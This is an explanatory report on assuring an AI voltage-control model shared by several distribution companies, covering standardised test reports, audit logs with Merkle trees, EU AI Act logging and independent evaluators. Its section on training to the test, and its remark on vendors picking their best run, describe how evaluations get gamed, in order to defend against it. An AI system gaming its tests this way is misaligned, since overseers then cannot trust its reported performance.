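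Passing the report on is harder. Section 105 of the Utilities Act 2000 makes it a crime to disclose information obtained under energy law about a particular business, unless the business consents or an exception applies. The exceptions let Ofgem disclose information to carry out its own functions or to help certain other public bodies carry out theirs. A warning to the other four companies could qualify if Ofgem considered it necessary to protect supplies. Ofgem probably could not use these exceptions to share the report with a sixth company that only wanted to compare products.

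The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill addresses part of this. The government introduced it in November 2025, and MPs gave it a second reading in January 2026. As introduced, the bill widened regulators' powers to share information with one another and with other public bodies. It also let them designate critical suppliers, which could bring a vendor that serves several network companies under direct supervision for the first time. It required companies to give initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, including for some events that could have caused serious disruption but did not. However, the bill dealt with the security of network and information systems and did not require anyone to evaluate an AI model's accuracy.

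Ofgem licenses every electricity distribution company in Great Britain, which gives it one advantage over a US state commission or an authority in a single EU country. It could collect all five companies' results and see that the failures were concentrated at one of them. It could probably also publish the total of three failures in 3,000 scenarios, since that figure would not identify any of the companies. The vendor might object, because the failure rate of its only voltage model is also information about its business.

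## Standardised test reports

Ofgem could meaningfully add up the five companies' results only if all five had run much the same test. Standardised test reports use fields, measures and test conditions that the parties agreed in advance, so that readers can compare reports from different sources.

Crash ratings already give car buyers a kind of standardised test report. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online essay about AI testing, cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent ratings since 1997. Manufacturers take part even though testing is voluntary. Euro NCAP sets the speed, barrier and dummies, so buyers can compare two cars without seeing the sensor data from either crash.

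### What must match before two reports are comparable

Two reports on the same AI model can give different results for reasons unrelated to the model. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores on nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, reported in 2023, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face traced conflicting scores for the LLaMA language model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, to different test software. The largest LLaMA model scored about 64% with two programs and 49% with a third, on the same questions. One program compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, while another compared the probabilities of the full answers.

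The definition of failure can matter just as much. Suppose the voltage stayed too high for two, four and 14 minutes in the fifth company's three failures. A company that ignored anything under ten minutes would have recorded only one failure. EN 50160, the European standard for supply voltage, uses ten-minute averages, so two minutes of high voltage might not register.

Even identical counts can produce different headline figures. After 600 scenarios without a failure, one company might report the 95% upper bound of 0.5%, while another might report a two-sided 95% interval from zero to 0.6%. Both are correct, and a report that includes the raw counts lets the reader calculate either one.

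A common test for voltage control would therefore need rules like these:

| What to fix | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 50 of each of 12 types, including broken cloud, drawn at random from the company's own weather and demand records |
| Failure | Any customer outside the permitted band for a minute or more |
| Measures | Failures in total and for each type, on the first try and across small variations |
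| Uncertainty | Raw counts and a one-sided 95% upper bound |
| Runs | Register the test before starting, and report every run after that, including abandoned ones |

The last rule is there because a vendor that can choose its best run can make a flawed system look clean.

A shared template without such rules achieves much less. Two companies could both fill in "600 scenarios, no failures, 95% confidence" even if one had simulated mild days and the other storms. The reports would look more comparable than they were, which may be worse than two obviously different documents.

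### What current proposals cover

Three proposals are useful starting points, although none was written for this kind of equipment. The first, a post by Canada's AI safety institute for the AAIMES Network, sets out what evaluators should publish. The second, the network's own *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), explains how to run a test. The third, a "system card" from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, is a form for documenting AI that a government body buys from an outside supplier. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) summarises how the card works.

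| | Canadian institute | International network | Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Evaluations of LLMs and systems built on them | Automated tests of LLMs, excluding agents | AI systems from outside suppliers |
| Purpose | State the intent and the context of use | Define what to measure before testing, and test in realistic conditions where practical | Decide whether a system suits a particular deployment |
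| Performance | Give the measures, the scoring method and, almost always, confidence intervals | Score every model the same way, run several trials per item and report uncertainty | A section on performance, with separate guidance on suitable evidence |
| What was tested | Version, settings and prompts | Version, provider, test code and settings | A section on the supply chain |
| Checks on the evaluator | Disclose any relationship with the developer or deployer | Keep full logs and a record of discarded settings | The customer reviews the evidence, and contracts require suppliers to share it |

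The Canadian institute uses an example to show why test reports should include uncertainty. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a second model scores 87, the two intervals overlap and the difference could be due to chance.

The network's advice is most useful on comparability. NAAIMES separates how a model produces its outputs from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same, but prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. The distribution companies aim to learn how the system performs as installed, so each should test with the settings it uses and report them. If five companies used very different settings, each report could be accurate, but readers should not simply add the results together.

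NAAIMES also warns that adjusting a system on the same cases used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A distribution company with 600 scenarios might use 450 to set its switching delays and keep 150 for the test. If the model passed all 150, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2%, four times the bound from passing all 600. A company with a simulator would do better to generate a few hundred more scenarios for tuning and keep all 600 for the test.

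The Turing Institute's card covers legal, security and ethical questions as well as test results. Its headings on supply chains and security would suit the voltage model, which depends on another company's solar forecast. But Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can become rubber-stamping if the buyer doesn't examine the evidence properly. They recommend investing in people who can review the cards, which a 20-person water company would struggle to do.

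None of these proposals specifies a voltage test or defines a voltage failure, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. NAAIMES explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results. UK AISI reported after a 2025 meeting that participants had reached no consensus on how flexible report templates should be. The Canadian institute wants some flexibility because rigid templates might encourage gaming. That is sensible for a template covering everything from chatbots to biology questions, but voltage control is a narrow task, so a voltage test could be much stricter.

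Researchers have also tried to establish which fields evaluators agree on. A 2026 study of evaluation reporting used the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before reconsidering their own. It had 121 participants in four groups. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices whose findings fed into a Delphi exercise, probably the same one. Two reviewers worked on each step to limit bias, but the review still relied on subjective judgment and favoured highly cited work.

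Consensus in such a study depends on the threshold, which researchers often set at 70% or 80% agreement. With 121 participants, a field could pass a 75% threshold even if all 25 members of one group rejected it, because the other 96 make up 79%. If those 25 were the vendors who had to supply the information, the field would often be left blank despite its broad support. For infrastructure, agreement within each group therefore matters more than overall agreement. Even unanimous support would show only that people want a field, and someone would still have to test whether it helps readers predict failures.

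### Single-try accuracy and consistency

Most AI test reports state how often a system succeeds on one try. An operator also needs to know whether the system will succeed every time it handles nearly the same situation.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 18 language models. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four, an original and three close variants that need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

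Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times. Its single-try accuracy is 83%. Of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers, only five leave out the wrong one, so the chance that four tries are all correct is 33%. The chance that at least one of the four is correct is 100%. A vendor could advertise any of these three figures.

The five best models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct tries on each of the four variants in a family, 16 correct answers in all, the average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

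A reader cannot work out from a model's overall accuracy how often it gets all 16 answers in a family right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all 16 right in 61% of families. If it instead gets every answer wrong in 3% of families and makes no other errors, it will get all 16 right in the other 97%. The best models were somewhere in between.

These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The results also apply most directly to LLMs, whose answers vary from one try to the next. A voltage controller may well give the same command every time it receives the same readings, in which case repeating a scenario exactly would add nothing. Variants of the scenario would be more useful. A tester could shift a cloud's arrival by 30 seconds or add a little noise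 to a sensor, and check whether the model still works.

Suppose two voltage models are tested on 100 scenarios, each in ten variants, and each model fails ten of its 1,000 runs. The first fails all ten variants of one scenario, while the second fails one variant in each of ten scenarios. Both are 99% accurate on a single run, but the first handles 99 scenarios consistently and the second only 90. The first is also easier to manage, because its operator can switch it off in the one situation it can't handle.

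Variants of a scenario are not independent trials, so a company that runs 600 scenarios in five variants each should still base its upper bound on 600 trials. Kelly and colleagues likewise treat each family as a single unit when they calculate confidence intervals.

### Certificates and safety manuals under IEC 61508

For decades, manufacturers have sold safety equipment on evidence that their customers mostly never see. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 means a chance of failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 each time it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

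A manufacturer can pay a certification body to examine its design documents, failure analysis and test records. The buyer receives a certificate that identifies the product, its version and the highest level for which it is suitable. The buyer also receives a safety manual with the failure rates, the conditions under which they hold, any restrictions on use, and instructions for periodic testing. The records behind these figures stay with the manufacturer and the certification body.

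A distribution company might buy a relay that disconnects capacitor banks when the voltage gets too high. Suppose the manual puts dangerous failures that the relay's own checks cannot detect at 100 per billion hours. If the company tests the relay once a year, a failed relay will go unnoticed for about half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 1 in 2,300 that the relay is broken when the company needs it. If the company tests it only every five years, the chance is about 1 in 460. The sensor and the switch can fail too, so the company has to add their chances of failure before it can claim a level for the whole function.

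This is a good division of labour. The manufacturer supplies a failure rate that holds for every customer, and the operator combines it with how often it tests its relays, which only the operator knows. The operator still has to trust the certifier, whose own credentials are a separate problem. The failure rates are often calculated from component databases rather than from observed relay failures.

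Learned components do not fit the scheme well. Electronic parts fail at random, at a fairly steady rate for much of their lives, so one failure rate can be used for many sites. A model, however, fails when it receives inputs it can't handle, and how often that happens depends on the weather and the network at each site.

Conventional software doesn't wear out either, so IEC 61508 prescribes development methods, which get stricter at higher levels. For example, engineers may have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They cannot trace a neural network's behaviour in this way. Updates are difficult for the same reason. When engineers change ordinary code, they can often show which functions the change affects and retest those. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour anywhere, so the safe assumption is that the old test results no longer apply.

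The 2010 edition of the standard rates the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. This entry covers one narrow use and predates modern neural networks, though people sometimes read it as a ban on AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI components by how far existing safety standards can be applied to them, but it contains no requirements that a product could be certified against.

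Using both methods is the practical choice for the voltage system. A conventional guard that blocks dangerous commands could have a certificate and a safety manual. The model behind it could have a test report with failure rates by scenario type, which would serve much the same purpose as the failure rates in the manual.

### A one-page report in three tiers

The fifth company could report its results on one page, with three levels of access. Each group of readers sees its own column and those to the left of it. The example assumes that the company used the common test and ran each scenario in five variants.

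| Field | Public | Added for other operators | Added for the regulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Voltage model, version 4.2 | At least 60 seconds between switching operations | Digital fingerprints of the model and settings files |
| Test | Common voltage test, first edition, 600 scenarios | 50 scenarios of each of 12 types | Scenario files and network model, open to inspection |
| Failure | Any customer outside the band for a minute or more | Excursions of two, four and 14 minutes | The lines affected and the voltages reached |
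| First try | 3 failures in 600, upper bound 1.3% | All three under broken cloud, 3 in 50 | Readings and commands for each failure |
| Consistency | 594 of 600 scenarios passed in all five variants | The other six were all broken cloud | Results of all 3,000 runs |
| Other runs | One, abandoned after 40 scenarios | The simulator crashed, with no model failures before then | Logs of the abandoned run |
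| Tester | Company staff, without the vendor | An engineer to contact | Names and qualifications |
| Changes since | None to the model or settings | No large solar farms connected | A list of network changes |
| Precautions | In place | Conventional control when solar output swings quickly | The exact threshold, and when the precaution began |

A member of the public learns that the model is imperfect, but not when it fails. Another operator learns enough to take precautions the same day. It can also see that broken cloud is a serious weakness, because three failures in 50 tests give an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate. This weakness is not visible in the total of three failures in 600. The regulator can check the other two columns against the files. An inspector can use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, to confirm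 that the company still runs the version it tested.

The sixth company fits neither column because it does not yet operate this model. The simplest solution is to let serious buyers read the second column under a non-disclosure agreement before they buy. Many vendors would resist, and the fifth company could agree only if its own contract allowed it to share results.

Splitting a report like this makes it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (a different Kelly), propose four levels of openness for experiments on how AI affects people's performance. At the first level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share their data and code, and at the third, an independent party verifies them. The fourth covers whether others can repeat the work. They cite a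 finding that about a quarter of articles contained significant coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

In their scheme, verification builds on sharing. The three-tier report would largely skip sharing and go from disclosure to verification by the regulator. That can work only if the regulator examines the files. If it just stores them, the public column contains only the company's unverified claims.

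### Whether vendors will train to the test

When a test is fixed, some vendors will design their products to pass it instead of to solve the problem. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US crash-testing body, took seven small SUVs with good ratings in a crash test of the driver's-side front corner and repeated the test on the passenger's side, which the ratings did not cover. Only one did well enough for a good rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested.

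AI has the same problem. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, head of methodology at the AI Evaluation Consensus project, discusses training to the test as a common failure. One defence is to withhold test cases, which keeps them out of training data. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion, because developers can use the published cases to generate more like them.

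The common voltage test has some built-in protection, because each company draws scenarios from its own network and the vendor does not see them beforehand. The vendor would know the 12 scenario types and could train for them. This is mostly desirable, because customers benefit if the vendor generates thousands of broken-cloud afternoons and the model learns to handle them.

The danger is what the 12 types leave out, like the passenger's side of the SUVs. The companies could reduce it by adding a few scenarios of an unannounced type to each test and reporting those results separately. They could also revise the list whenever an incident reveals a new type of failure. Each revision makes old and new reports harder to compare, so companies should run both the old and new versions of the test for one round.

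### Whether results carry over to another site

A standardised report cannot make results from one network valid on another. A more serious objection is that standardisation might hide the differences between the networks, because readers will put the results in one column and rank them.

One remedy is to split the test into two parts. Every company would run the first part on the same reference network, which would make results comparable between vendors and versions, though they may not represent any real site. Suitable networks already exist. The engineering association IEEE has published model distribution lines, known as test feeders, since the early 1990s so that engineers can check and compare their software. The second part would use the company's own network. If the model did well on the first part and badly on the second, the company would know to look for something unusual about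 its site.

The breakdown by scenario type also helps the sixth company estimate its own failure rate. Broken cloud made up 50 of the fifth company's 600 scenarios, and the model failed 6% of those on the first try. If the sixth company expects broken cloud in 20% of its scenarios, its failure rate might be about 1.2%, compared with 0.5% at the fifth. This assumes that broken cloud is equally difficult on both networks, which may not be true if the sixth company has longer lines or slower switches.

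The sixth company should therefore still run its own test of the model before relying on it. The report makes that test cheaper and better because the company can use it to choose which conditions to test. It could start with 300 broken-cloud afternoons on its own network. If the model failed on about 6% of them, as it did at the fifth company, the company would see about 18 failures before connecting the model to any switches.

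## Common audit logs

Once a distribution company connects the voltage model to real switches, it can keep an audit log, which is a time-ordered record of an AI system's inputs, its outputs and the effects of those outputs. The company keeps the log so that others can check it later.

Unlike an evaluation, which tests a system under conditions a tester chose, a log records what the system did under the conditions that happened to occur. If the model makes a decision every 30 seconds, a year's log has about a million entries. Most of them come from ordinary weather, so a year without a failure is weaker evidence than the number of entries suggests. If broken cloud occurred on only ten afternoons, the log contains roughly ten trials of the condition that matters. Ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Fifty clean afternoons in a simulator would lower that bound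 to about 6%.

Unlike a test, a log also shows how often each condition occurs at the site, which an engineer needs to reweight test results from elsewhere. It may also record failures that nobody thought to simulate.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the vendor monitor its product after sale, and help the operator monitor the system in use. The requirement applies to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page.

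The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The article lists none for infrastructure. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, advises deriving the fields to log from the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. This is sensible, but a vendor that never identified broken cloud as a risk would have little reason to log solar output minute by minute.

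The vendor and the operator must each keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the vendor's duty covers only logs "under their control". If the model runs on the distribution company's own servers, the vendor may have no logs to keep.

Six months is a short retention period for voltage control logs. A company that wants to compare this summer's windy afternoons with last summer's needs more than a year of logs. The vendor, by contrast, has to keep its technical documentation for ten years. Storage limits hardly justify such a short period for logs, since a million entries of two kilobytes each take up about two gigabytes. National authorities can request the logs, but the Act gives other operators no right to see them.

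### The two draft standards

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, and its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, should supply some of the missing detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard contains the technical specification, while the European one connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, a vendor that follows it could be legally presumed to comply with the Act.

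Neither standard was finished by the summer of 2026. On 5 June, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 had gone to national standards bodies for comment. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, listed 27 July as the closing date for comments in *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026). A July data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still showed both as under development. Voting on a final draft normally takes about two months, so ISO may have published ISO/IEC 24970 since then.

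The European one may take longer. The European standards body CEN lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty applies. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure by CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, that could speed up the work. If the national bodies approve a draft at the comment stage, it can skip the final vote, and their comments are held over for the next version. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the first standard published in support of the Act covers vendors' quality management.

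Under the draft international standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN, 2025), the vendor selects which events to log according to risk. Possible triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, signs of an attack, drift in the model's behaviour and human intervention. A log entry can include a timestamp, the component or person it came from, an event-type code, the data and a severity rating. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

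The cloud problem might not set off any of these triggers. The readings can look normal while the model works as designed and no software reports an error. A minute later the voltage leaves the permitted band, but the log includes this only if the vendor decided to record it. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the drafts, lists what logs must capture, which is mostly error messages, recovery steps and basic context. It adds that the standard imposes no fixed schema and that the data structure in the annex is just an example. Two companies could both comply and still have logs that would need a lot of conversion before anyone could compare them.

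The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is clearer about the log's purpose. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the vendor to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The voltage model could meet both conditions and still make a bad decision. The definition also leaves out checks by the operator or anyone else.

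Two provisions in this draft would help the distribution companies. An "event" can be an expected change that does not occur, so the log could record that the model failed to disconnect a capacitor bank when the sun came out. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the vendor must also provide for keeping the logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause, which may take much longer than six months. However, damage to property and disruption of infrastructure count as harm only if they can injure people or interfere with fundamental rights. High voltage that ruined a factory's machines without endangering anyone might not count.

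### Reconstructing one switching decision

A common log for voltage control would have to be stricter than either draft. Suppose the second distribution company has not heard about the cloud problem. At 14:07 on a windy day, its model connects a capacitor bank, and some customers' voltage soon rises above the permitted maximum of 253 volts. An investigator would need eight fields to reconstruct what happened.

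| Field | Entry for 14:07 | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, with a fingerprint of the file | Low, though it shows which known flaws apply |
| Inputs | Lowest voltage 208 V; solar output down 60% in two minutes; solar forecast | High, because it reveals the state of the network |
| Output | Connect bank 7 | Moderate, because inputs and outputs together help a competitor copy the model |
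| Confidence | 99% that every customer will stay within the band | Moderate, because low values point to weak spots |
| Limits applied | 207 to 253 V; 60 seconds between operations; guard approved | High, because it shows what the guard lets through |
| Human action | None | Moderate, because it may identify staff |
| Command sent | "Close", to bank 7 at 14:07:02 | High if it includes network addresses |
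| Physical result | Bank closed at 14:07:04; highest voltage 256 V at 14:08:30 | High, because it reveals the state of the network and could support a lawsuit |

The investigator can narrow down the cause by comparing fields. If the command differs from the model's output, something between the model and the switch changed the instruction. If the bank stays open after a command to close, the switch probably jammed. Here the output, the command and the switch's movement all agree, so the cause is more likely to be the inputs or the model itself.

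Logged confidence is mainly useful across many decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions logged at 99%, the voltage should have stayed within the band after about 990. If it did so after only 950, the model is overconfident and staff should discount its figures. When the system only advises, the human field should also record how long an engineer looked at each recommendation, which would show whether approvals typically took two minutes or two seconds.

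These eight fields come from at least three places: the vendor's software, the guard and the SCADA system. The company needs to label each decision with a number that all three record, and to synchronise the three clocks. If the SCADA clock were 90 seconds behind the vendor's, the log would show the voltage peaking two seconds before the model sent its command. The international draft requires vendors to justify the accuracy of their timestamps but lets them decide how accurate the timestamps need to be. To combine these records, a common log should probably require timestamps accurate to within one second.

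### Hashes, hash chains and Merkle trees

The second company has a motive to edit this entry, perhaps by changing 256 volts to 252. Cryptography can let others detect such a change, though it cannot stop a company from editing its own files.

The basic tool is a hash, a digital fingerprint that could also identify the model's files in a test report. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one digit of a log entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. The hash does not directly reveal the entry, but someone could still guess likely entries, hash them and look for a match. To prevent this, the company should add a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

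A hash stored beside its entry does not protect against the company, which can change the entry and recalculate the hash. A hash chain makes this harder. The company calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so editing the 14:07 entry would change its hash and every later one.

The company could still recalculate the whole chain from 14:07 onwards, so it has to regularly publish the latest hash or give it to someone it does not control. In 1995, a company called Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records every week in the *New York Times*, where nobody could alter it afterwards.

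To let an inspector check a single entry in a hash chain, the company might have to supply a hash for every later entry, which could mean a million hashes. A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The company hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash, called the root, is left.

Suppose a log has eight entries, and the company has published the root. The company can prove to the inspector that entry 3 belongs to the log by showing the entry and three hashes.

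| Round | What the inspector has | Hash that the company supplies | What the two produce together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of entry 3 | Hash of entry 4 | Hash covering entries 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Hash covering entries 3 and 4 | Hash covering entries 1 and 2 | Hash covering entries 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Hash covering entries 1 to 4 | Hash covering entries 5 to 8 | The root |

If the inspector's result matches the published root, entry 3 was in the log when the company published the root. To pass off an altered entry, the company would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which would mean breaking the hash function. The inspector never sees the other seven entries.

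Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can handle. Twenty hashes are enough for 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries, which is about 364 days of decisions at one every 30 seconds. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the whole proof is 640 bytes.

### Checking a log without reading it

Suppose the second company publishes its root every hour, including at 15:00 on the day of the incident. Anyone can save a copy, and the root reveals nothing about the entries. If a court obtains the 14:07 entry two years later, it can use 20 hashes and the saved 15:00 root to confirm that the entry has not changed since then.

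Outsiders can also check the log as it grows. The company can produce a similarly short proof that the log behind the 16:00 root contains every entry behind the 15:00 root, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. If it had deleted or rewritten an old entry, it could not produce this proof.

The company could still have altered the entry during the 53 minutes between the decision and the next root, so it would be better to publish a root every minute. It could also have left out an embarrassing entry from the start. A fixed schedule makes that harder, because a log with one entry every 30 seconds should grow by exactly 120 entries an hour, and the company would have to invent an entry to replace any it left out.

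The web has used this method on a large scale for years. A browser trusts a website partly because an organisation called a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the site's name to its encryption key. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing certificate transparency, in which public logs built as Merkle trees record the certificates that authorities issue. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required evidence that new certificates have been logged.

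The system has exposed bad certificates and a faulty log. In 2015, Google found from the logs that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com that Google never requested. In 2021, one wrong bit in a log run by DigiCert left the entries inconsistent with the published root, and DigiCert had to stop using that log for new certificates.

In certificate transparency, too, a log operator might show different roots to different people, who can detect this by comparing the roots they received. The second distribution company could likewise send every root to the vendor, the regulator and the other four companies without revealing anything confidential.

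This precedent covers only part of what the distribution companies need, though. Google could read the certificates in the logs and knew which ones it had requested. Outsiders can verify that nobody has rewritten the second company's log, but they cannot notice a bad decision in it because they cannot read it.

### Accurate records of false readings

A log can be complete and unaltered and still contain false information. If a voltage sensor sticks at 231 volts, the company will keep logging 231 volts and publish a root that covers those entries. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while it fed previously recorded normal readings to the control system, so a tamper-proof log of those readings would have shown normal operation.

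Some sensors can sign their measurements. Attestation, a signed statement that a particular program ran on particular inputs, can protect later steps. A signature shows which device sent a reading, but the device may still be broken. A more useful check is to compare the log with a measurement that the model does not rely on. If customers' smart meters recorded 256 volts while the log showed 231, an engineer would know that at least one of the instruments was wrong.

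Even a log with correct readings does not show that a decision was good. At 14:07 the second company was using the approved version, its sensors were working, the guard approved the command and the model was 99% confident, so every field up to the physical result looks fine. To judge the decision, an engineer has to calculate what would have happened if the bank had stayed disconnected. That requires a power-flow calculation and a model of the network, which the log does not contain. The lowest voltage was 208 volts, just inside the band. If the voltage would have stayed above 207 until the cloud passed, the model should have done nothing.

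### What a shared log gives away

Someone has to read at least part of a log to learn from it. A year of the second company's entries would show when a factory runs its night shift, which lines have little spare capacity and how the network responds to a storm. Removing the company's name would not help much if someone could match the readings to local weather. The vendor also objects, because a million pairs of inputs and outputs would give a competitor a good training set for copying its model.

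If the company published a root each time the model operated a switch, an outsider could tell how busy the network was. Publishing roots on a fixed timetable avoids this.

A common format lets companies share much less data. All five could run the same query on their own logs, such as "On how many afternoons did solar output change by more than half within five minutes, and on how many of those did any customer's voltage leave the band?" Each would report two numbers. If the totals were 46 such afternoons, five of them with voltage excursions, the companies would discover the cloud problem without exchanging any voltage readings. The totals are meaningful only if all five companies record solar output at the same intervals and define an excursion in the same way. I think being able to compare totals is a stronger reason for a common format than the possibility that a company would share its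 whole log.

A company could still report false numbers. An inspector could guard against this by choosing 100 entries at random and comparing them with customers' meter readings. If the company had falsified 3% of its entries, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. The published root prevents the company from correcting false entries after it learns which ones the inspector has chosen.

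### Flight recorders and grid recorders

Airlines have used a common log for decades without sharing their records with competitors. US rules require newer airliners to record 88 types of data, such as altitude, engine thrust and control positions, and to keep at least the last 25 hours. The rules also specify how accurately and how often the recorder must take each measurement, so investigators can interpret data from any airline.

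The common format is useful because an investigator has a legal right to the data. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes possession of the recorders, and the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer usually contribute technical staff. The board publishes its findings and safety recommendations but cannot legally release the cockpit audio. Other airlines that fly the same aircraft can act on the findings without exchanging recordings.

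High-voltage grids have a similar arrangement. After the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, investigators struggled to establish the order of events because many recorders' clocks did not agree. NERC's PRC-002 standard now requires recorders at selected sites to keep time to within two milliseconds. Their owners must supply the data in common file formats, normally within 30 days of a request from NERC or certain other bodies. The standard covers currents, voltages and the positions of circuit breakers. It does not require a record of what an AI model recommended, and it mostly excludes local distribution.

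For the voltage model, the EU's rules give authorities legal access to the logs but don't provide the common format. An authority could request logs from five companies and receive five different layouts, with no assurance that any included the physical result. Adding the eight fields to a standard for this one use would be modest work compared with what aviation has done.

Legal access after an accident would still miss most of the evidence about the cloud problem. Everyone notices a plane crash, but no authority is likely to investigate the excursion at 14:07, which may have damaged a few refrigerators on one street. Someone would have to compare small failures at several companies to see the pattern. The five companies would need to choose a reader they all trusted with their logs, or at least with their answers to the same questions.

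## Trusted third parties between operators, vendors and regulators

The five distribution companies could give their logs and test results to a trusted third party, a body that sees confidential evidence from several parties and shares only its findings or pooled figures. This could be an evaluator that tests one system and certifies whether it meets a requirement, a clearing house that collects reports from many companies and looks for patterns, or a peer body that sends experienced staff from its member companies to inspect another member in private.

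Any of these might uncover the cloud problem. An evaluator might simulate broken cloud. A clearing house might notice that two companies reported high voltage in similar weather. A visiting engineer from a peer body might ask why the fifth company switches its model off on windy afternoons.

### The evaluation boundary

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators should work. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would check an AI system against a stated requirement within an "evaluation boundary", and its findings would apply only inside that boundary. The boundary records the system's version, components, permitted uses and operating environment, the data it relies on, who can overrule it, and whatever the evaluator left out.

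For the fifth company, the boundary of the finding might be version 4.2 of the voltage model, running on the company's own network with its own settings, guard and solar forecast. The sixth company could not rely on the finding because its network is different, and the fifth could no longer rely on it once the vendor updated the model. These limits are strict because failure rates vary a lot between sites and versions.

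Evaluating a model separately for each company is also expensive. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper for techUK (Buckley, 2026), notes that most infrastructure companies buy AI rather than build it, and recommends reusable evidence to reduce costs for buyers and suppliers. Evaluators can reuse evidence and still test at each site if they separate the general tests from the site tests. Suppose an evaluation costs £100,000, with £60,000 for testing the model on a reference network and £40,000 for testing it at the customer's site. Five separate evaluations would cost £500,000. If the five companies shared the reference test, they would pay £260,000 in total and each would still have evidence about its own network.

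Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to write down their plan before testing and to report any later exploration separately, which would make it harder to present only the best run. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence". For example, if the vendor refused to explain how the solar forecast handles cloud, the report would list the forecast as unassessed rather than passed. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

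Only some systems would need an outside evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria, which would include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts, how many people it affects, and whether existing oversight can assess it. The voltage model operates switches without approval and affects thousands of customers, and a state utility commission probably could not test it, so it looks like a good candidate. A tool that suggests maintenance dates for an engineer to review probably would not need an outside evaluator.

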